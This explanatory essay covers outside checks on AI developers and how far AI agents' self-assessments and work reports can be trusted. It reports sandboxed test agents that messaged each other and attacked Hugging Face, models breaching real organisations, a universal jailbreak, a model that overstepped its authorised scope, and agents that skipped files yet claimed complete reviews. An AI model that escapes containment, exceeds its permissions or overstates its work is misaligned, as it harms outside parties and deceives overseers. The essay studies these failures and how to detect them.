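In November METR published findings from much deeper access to Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October it studied the company's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. As Infobae reports, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate is also very uncertain.

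Six weeks earlier, the Opus 5.5 card had reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI. METR's figures don't flatly contradict this. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. The ends of the confidence interval would give 1.4 and 2.4. That range includes the threshold of 2, so on this rough division the data can't show whether Anthropic has reached it.

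Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence differently. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its own "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The disagreement is partly about what words such as "sustained" and "attributable" mean. Anthropic sets the threshold and can revise it, and the August risk report lists an updated version among the changes to its policy.

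Estimates of acceleration also depend on which models they include. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released, so someone with access only to products on sale could not have produced it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models finished training between July and October.

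METR's figure is also open to doubt. Its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate progress, and the years before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. However, thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so the result probably doesn't just reflect the researchers' expectations.

Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of what METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

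### Safeguards and sealed environments

Safeguard testers need access to the version that will be released. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, spent six hours attacking its safeguards against use in cyberattacks and found a universal jailbreak, a method that generally bypasses them. According to Transformer, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. It also said its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. AISI could not properly test that version.

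OpenAI's reply may be true, but read narrowly it covers only attacks that somebody had already found. AISI had just found a new one in a working day. If its experts would find a remaining weakness of this kind in 80% of six-hour attempts, a second attempt that found nothing would have made the odds that the safeguards were sound five times higher. Another day of testing would have been a small delay for that much evidence.

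Outsiders are least able to check the claim that a test environment is sealed. Developers test AI systems' cyber skills in sandboxes, computer environments that should have no way out. In July, agents in an OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI then temporarily shut down the service it used for training and restored it with many more restrictions.

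Anthropic disclosed a similar failure in July. Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

An evaluator with inside access could check the sandbox simply by running a program in it that tries to contact an outside server. The evaluator should repeat the check without warning, because configurations change. The check would cover only the routes out that the evaluator had thought of, and a capable model might find another. The company that supplies the network may also have records of outgoing traffic, which would be independent of the developer's own monitoring.

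### When the developer says "not ready"

Developers sometimes report against their own interest. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal story that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. The two stories therefore count as one source.

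A developer's admission that its model is not ready deserves more weight than a claim that it is, because shelving a finished model is expensive. Suppose a developer shelves 30% of its unready models and 2% of its ready ones, the latter for commercial reasons that it presents as caution. Learning that it shelved a model then multiplies the odds that the model is unready by 15. If the chance of readiness was 50% beforehand, it falls to about 6%.

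On the same figures, however, the developer releases 70% of its unready models. So the shelving is strong evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra but very weak evidence about the models OpenAI did release. To judge those, a reader would need to know how many models OpenAI released despite their failing the same tests.

Some admissions also serve as advertising. In August OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra might have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. The announcement committed the company to costly restrictions, but it also signaled to customers and investors that the model was exceptionally powerful.

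Announcements of restraint need checking too. *Research acceleration*, published by OpenAI, gives figures on what happened after the company restricted work on Astra on 7 August. In the next week, the computing power allotted to models of Astra's class in one kind of training fell by 59.2%, but an increase for other models made up about 85% of the loss. Anyone who had heard only about the restriction might have thought that OpenAI's training as a whole had slowed sharply.

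### Who may check, and who has to listen

Several kinds of outside checking exist or are on the way, and they bind developers to very different degrees:

| Arrangement | What it provides | How far it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes, such as AISI and its American counterpart CAISI | Tests before release | The company offers access and need not follow the advice |
| Non-profit evaluators, such as METR | Tests, reviews of risk reports, sometimes internal data | The company sets the terms |
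| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the company | A company's public commitment |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary |
| Illinois law SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Legal duty |
| EU Artificial Intelligence Act | Official evaluations of general-purpose models | Legal duty, with fines |

OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential information, and says it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, though it considered this kind of work an excellent step forward.

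Embedded evaluators might learn more, because they would be present between releases. Anthropic committed to them in September, and OpenAI promised to match the commitment. Anthropic had started the November study earlier as a separate project, though McCandlish called it a good illustration of why the company favours such evaluators. But a company can withdraw such a commitment when it becomes inconvenient.

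The White House accord has a similar weakness, since an outside auditor is useful under a self-policing agreement only as long as the company wants one. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September, and the Associated Press reported it under the headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

The Illinois audits will be compulsory. But if the Gujarat experiment is a guide, how much they reveal will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors and whether anyone rechecks their tests.

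The EU has the strongest powers of these. Under its Artificial Intelligence Act (2024), the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to provide documents and give access to the model through an API or source code. It can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so an official evaluation may begin only after people have started using it.

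### Secrecy, security and too few auditors

McCandlish's argument for secrecy is partly right, because if METR had published exactly why Anthropic was speeding up, competitors could have copied what it was doing. But Anthropic could give a second group the same access without making the evidence public. That group could check METR's conclusions and publish only whether it agreed. METR could also state how confident it would be without the evidence that Anthropic removed, so that readers would know how much its confidence depended on evidence they couldn't see.

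Giving outsiders access to an unrestricted model also creates a security risk, because any of them could leak it or lose control of it. Testers can reduce this risk by working on the developer's computers. Developers' own security is also imperfect. Transformer mentions a leak involving Anthropic's Mythos model in the same week in April that it criticised OpenAI.

The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to answer. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each needed days of work from experts on its exact question. Within nine months, METR worked on the Opus 4.6 risk report, GPT-5.6 Sol, the Hugging Face attack, Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's pace of development. It may be very good at this work, but if its methods miss a kind of problem, all five investigations may have missed it. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*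 that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though it gets free use of their models. It also depends on those companies to invite it back.

Developers can object that outsiders will misunderstand a system they didn't build, as happened with the ARC-AGI-3 scores. To fix this, the developer explained its settings and the tester ran both versions. An evaluator testing for dangerous capabilities should ask for the same help. The evaluator should also ask the developer to sign a statement that it knows of no settings that would raise the score, because the developer has little reason to volunteer such settings.

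Thorough checks also take time. METR spent about eleven weeks on its study of Anthropic, while only 60 days separated the releases of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A company that waited for a study of that depth before every release would fall behind competitors that didn't. Evaluators who worked inside the company all year could do the slow work in advance, such as learning how its tests work and whether its sandboxes are secure. They would then need only a few days with each finished model.

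## AI systems' claims about what they can do

Suppose the hospital asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software by itself, to repair the program that books its operating theatres. The medical director can ask the agent beforehand how likely it is to succeed, and the agent will report what it has done when it stops, so both claims come from the system that does the work.

An AI agent has no fee or reputation at stake, so some of the reasons for doubting a surgeon's claim don't apply. But its training may have rewarded it for sounding successful, and it often starts a job with no record of how earlier ones went. Unlike with a surgeon, the director can have someone give the same model a thousand tasks, ask for a forecast before each one, and compare the forecasts with the results.

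### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually gauge a model's confidence by asking it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) showed each model a programming problem, told it not to solve the problem yet, and warned that a later failure would have very serious consequences. They then asked for the percentage chance that it would solve the problem in one attempt. Separately, they gave the model the problem to solve and tested its code.

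Researchers can measure calibration by comparing the average forecast with the actual success rate. They often measure discrimination with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5 on average, and one that ranks every success above every failure scores 1.

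For example, suppose a model forecasts its chance of success on each of five tasks, then attempts them. It succeeds on three, with forecasts of 90%, 80% and 60%, and fails on two, with forecasts of 85% and 50%. Its average forecast is 73% and its success rate is 60%, so it is overconfident by 13 percentage points. The success has the higher forecast in four of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 0.67.

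Subtracting 13 points from every forecast would correct the average, but the AUROC would stay at 0.67 because the order wouldn't change.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. The model in the example scores 0.237, hardly better than the 0.240 it would get by forecasting 60% every time. After the subtraction, it scores 0.220.

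AUROC can be roughly converted into a likelihood ratio. Suppose the forecasts for successes and for failures follow two bell curves of equal width, and the director treats any forecast above the midpoint between their peaks as a "yes". A "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 if the AUROC is 0.6, and about 1.8 if it is 0.7.

### Forecasts before and during the work

Barkan and colleagues first asked models from three families, Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python problems. The researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model could have used it to solve a problem before giving its forecast. Every model overestimated how many problems it would solve, though most were better than chance at predicting which ones (an AUROC above 0.5). More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and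 GPT models showed no such trend.

In a second experiment, each model was offered nine programming jobs, one after another. It could decline a job, but if it accepted, it earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for wrong code. It had a 50% chance of being able to do each job, so accepting every job would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the jobs it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per job offered. The model could see its earlier decisions and results, and it was told that past failures were a sign of overconfidence.

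GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many jobs as before and made almost no profit. By the fifth job, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profits rose even though it had become no better at telling which jobs it could do. Being more selective raises profits even when a model's forecasts are only slightly informative. For example, a model that accepts 65% of the jobs it can do and 35% of those it can't earns 15 cents per job.

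The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but several models learned little. All of them still estimated their average chance of success at above 50%, despite evidence that they failed half the time. Their decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, so the poor results came mainly from the forecasts.

The third experiment used 499 repair tasks on real software from the SWE-bench Verified test. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models could take up to 70 actions per task and gave a new forecast after each action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, had significantly better discrimination after the work than after the first action. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

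The Sonnet models quickly became confident in repairs that would succeed. But their confidence in repairs that would fail also gradually rose, so their later forecasts were worse at distinguishing which repairs would succeed.

These models have since had several successors, so their results may not apply to current models. The study is better evidence that general ability and self-knowledge can improve at different rates.

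### Why seeing the solution did not help

A reviewer who can see the finished work should judge it better than one who has seen only the task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models on 100 harder software tasks. For each attempt, a separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. This agent could read the files but not test the solution.

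| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After seeing the solution | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After instructions to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude before the work, and 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 after the agents had seen the solution. The study found no sign of the improvement one would expect. With only 100 tasks, the declines could be due to chance, so they don't show that seeing the solution makes judgement worse.

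Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and warned that the exact name of an internal setting might be hard to find. After seeing a tidy solution, it estimated 82%, but the solution failed.

Drops in confidence during the work were no more useful. Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's, but the drops were about as large in successful attempts as in failed ones. Claude's were even slightly larger in the successful ones. If the director stopped the agent whenever its confidence fell, he would stop good repairs about as often as bad ones. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work.

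Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a small change in a library catalogue an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, because it correctly noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information.

For GPT, though, the instruction lowered estimates by 11 points for good solutions and 12 points for bad ones. This was no better than subtracting a constant from every estimate, and a simple statistical correction to GPT's ordinary estimates calibrated them much better. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for bad solutions than for good ones, which would be an improvement, but those differences could be due to chance.

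### Training a model to predict failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to improve a model's forecasts of its own success. The main experiment used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. At every step, the model wrote an action and its estimate of the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. Hathidara ran six attempts at each task and rewarded the model both for succeeding and for forecasts with a good Brier score.

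The Brier score suits this purpose because a model gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting its actual estimate. If the true chance is 30%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 30% and 0.57 for a forecast of 90%.

After training, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual frequency of success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Much of this improvement came from lowering its stated confidence, since only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, depending on the version of the reward.

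Discrimination also improved, at least early in an attempt, with the AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Training the model only to write its forecasts in the right format produced almost no gain, so the improvement probably came from the reward for accuracy. The model succeeded at about as many tasks as before. Hathidara trained each version only once, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

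Hathidara tested whether the model had learned anything beyond elapsed time by comparing it with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but they contained only 6% of the steps, so failed attempts lasted roughly four times as long and most late steps came from failures. The baseline matched or beat the trained model over whole attempts but was no better than chance over the first three steps, so the model's early forecasts did contain information beyond the step count.

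The model had mainly learned which tasks it would fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, training did not clearly improve its forecasts in ALFWorld. In a second game, TextWorld, training helped in the first few steps, but the benefit faded. A hospital could use forecasts like these to decide which repairs to give the agent, but they would be much less useful for deciding whether to accept a particular repair.

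### Reports of finished work

Most users never ask for a forecast. They read the agent's final report and decide whether to accept the work.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, five jobs that required them to review a set of files. One was a security audit of billing software. The researchers checked each report against the agent's own record of what it had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. They also planted defects for the agents to find.

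| What the agent did and reported | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 32% | 32% |
| Skipped files and said so | 13% | 77% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 19% | 42% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 36% | 58% |

Assuming that agents that covered every file reported no gaps, only 37% of the reports that admitted no gap described a complete review. A user would have put the chance at 32% before reading the report, so a report that admits no gap is almost no evidence that the review was complete. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew that more checking was needed.

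These rates come from deliberately demanding jobs, and simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the same behaviour. In another experiment with six of the models, the researchers told agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents. The agents covered more files, but in 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, they did not disclose this.

False reports are also common in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. That 37% can include reports on finished jobs, since a wrong count of files also qualifies as a false claim.

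Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated the agent's success. In one case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong place, which the tests couldn't detect, so the user's request was still unfulfilled.

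None of this shows an intention to deceive. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, much as factory owners in Gujarat rewarded auditors for convenient readings. They report that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by an earlier model, o3, and tried to fix this by rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 94% of the reviews they left incomplete. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training was the cause.

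False claims of success seem rarer when someone else can check the result. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. AI agents claimed success in 45% of the failed airline cases and 47% of the failed retail cases, but in only 3% of the failed telecom cases, where the simulated customer could check the result independently.

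If we exclude unclear closing messages and assume that agents announce every real success, a claim of success has a likelihood ratio below 2 in the airline and retail cases and about 27 in the telecom cases. The customer's ability to check may not explain the whole gap, because the telecom tasks may have differed in other ways.

### How models compare with people

People's self-ratings and models' forecasts seem to be about equally informative. If the top half of performers count as successful, the correlation of .29 between people's self-ratings and their performance corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63. That is near the top of the range that Kaddour and colleagues found for forecasts models made before starting a task. The comparison is rough because the human studies rank different people, while the AI studies rank different tasks for one model.

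Barkan and colleagues cite a more direct comparison, in which people and models answered the same questions about trivia and drawings. The models were generally about as good as people, or better, at judging which answers they would get right. Another study they cite found that task difficulty affects models' calibration less than people's. A user therefore can't assume that a model will underrate itself on easy tasks, as people often do.

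The biggest practical difference between AI models and people is that models are much easier to test. Testing a model on a thousand suitable tasks would measure its success rate to within about three percentage points. The result also applies to every other copy of that model used in the same way, whereas one surgeon's record is weak evidence of another's skill. A new version of the model, or different software around it, needs new tests. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

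Even when an AI system's success rate is accurate, the result of any single job is uncertain. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on building other agents and scored the results on cases the builders had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol built the same tutoring feature three times under the same conditions and scored 33, 33 and 91 out of 100. A director who had seen only the third attempt would probably have expected too much of the next one.

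### When one model checks another

Because copies of an AI agent are similar, testing one tells us about the others, but it also means they are poor checks on each other. If one copy misunderstands how a hospital books emergency operations, another may well make the same mistake.

Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the three models predicted whether an attempt at each task would succeed. Before the work began, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the reviewers looked for bugs, all three agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct.

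Much of the original agreement probably came from general optimism, which a user with good records could correct. Shared blind spots are harder to correct, because adjusting the numbers won't reveal a problem that all the models miss. If the second model has a fair chance of repeating the first one's mistake, its approval should only slightly raise the odds that the first model is right, as with an inspector who may have copied a colleague's result.

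Using a different model for the review doesn't make it independent if both models rely on the same report. Advani asked five models, in several ways, to judge whether customer-service agents had succeeded. None scored above an AUROC of 0.65, even with the full task specification. Confident wording from the agent raised the judges' ratings by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had succeeded.

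A model can be a much better reviewer when it compares each claim with the record of the work. Yang and colleagues built such a checker with GPT-6 Astra and a list of common kinds of false claim. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% when they gave the same model the report and the record and asked it to find unfaithful claims. By these figures, passing the checker multiplies the odds that a claim is faithful by about 7.5, while passing the simpler review multiplies them by 2.4. The comparison relies on the researchers' own judgement of which claims were faithful, and they also designed the checker.

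### Which self-reports to trust

The director should give the most weight to admissions. Wang and colleagues compared 61 final reports with the builders' own records and found that the records contradicted nine, all of which claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure. The numbers are small, but they fit the general rule that admissions against the speaker's interest are more informative. An admission loses this value if it is routine, as when a model ends every report with "I may have missed something."

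Specific claims are also useful, mainly because they are easy to check. In one of the sessions Yang and colleagues studied, an agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14. The user questioned the number, and a single command to check the folder showed that there were 10. A vague claim such as "The task list is up to date" would have been harder to refute.

| The agent's report | How to use it | Outside check |
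|---|---|---|
| "I did not open these 12 files" | Believe it unless the record says otherwise | Have someone review those files |
| "I ran this test and it passed" | Treat it as a claim about that test only | Find the result in the record and ask what the test covers |
| "I have a 90% chance of fixing this" | Use it to compare jobs | Replace the number with the success rate of past jobs rated 90% |
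| "Everything is done and working" | Give it little weight | Try the repaired program on cases the agent hasn't seen |
| "Another model has approved the work" | Ask what that model examined | Have it check each claim against the record, or run a separate test |

The most important test of an agent is how it performs on cases it hasn't seen. In a study by Wang and colleagues, builders could try their work on a few sample cases. Eleven of the agents built from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on those samples but averaged only 9.9 on the hidden cases.

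Before the agent starts work on the booking program, the director could ask a scheduler to write down ten awkward bookings, such as an emergency that displaces a planned operation, and keep the list from the agent. When the agent stops work, the director can ask it which parts it did not finish or test, and then have the scheduler enter the ten bookings in a copy of the system that contains no real patient data.
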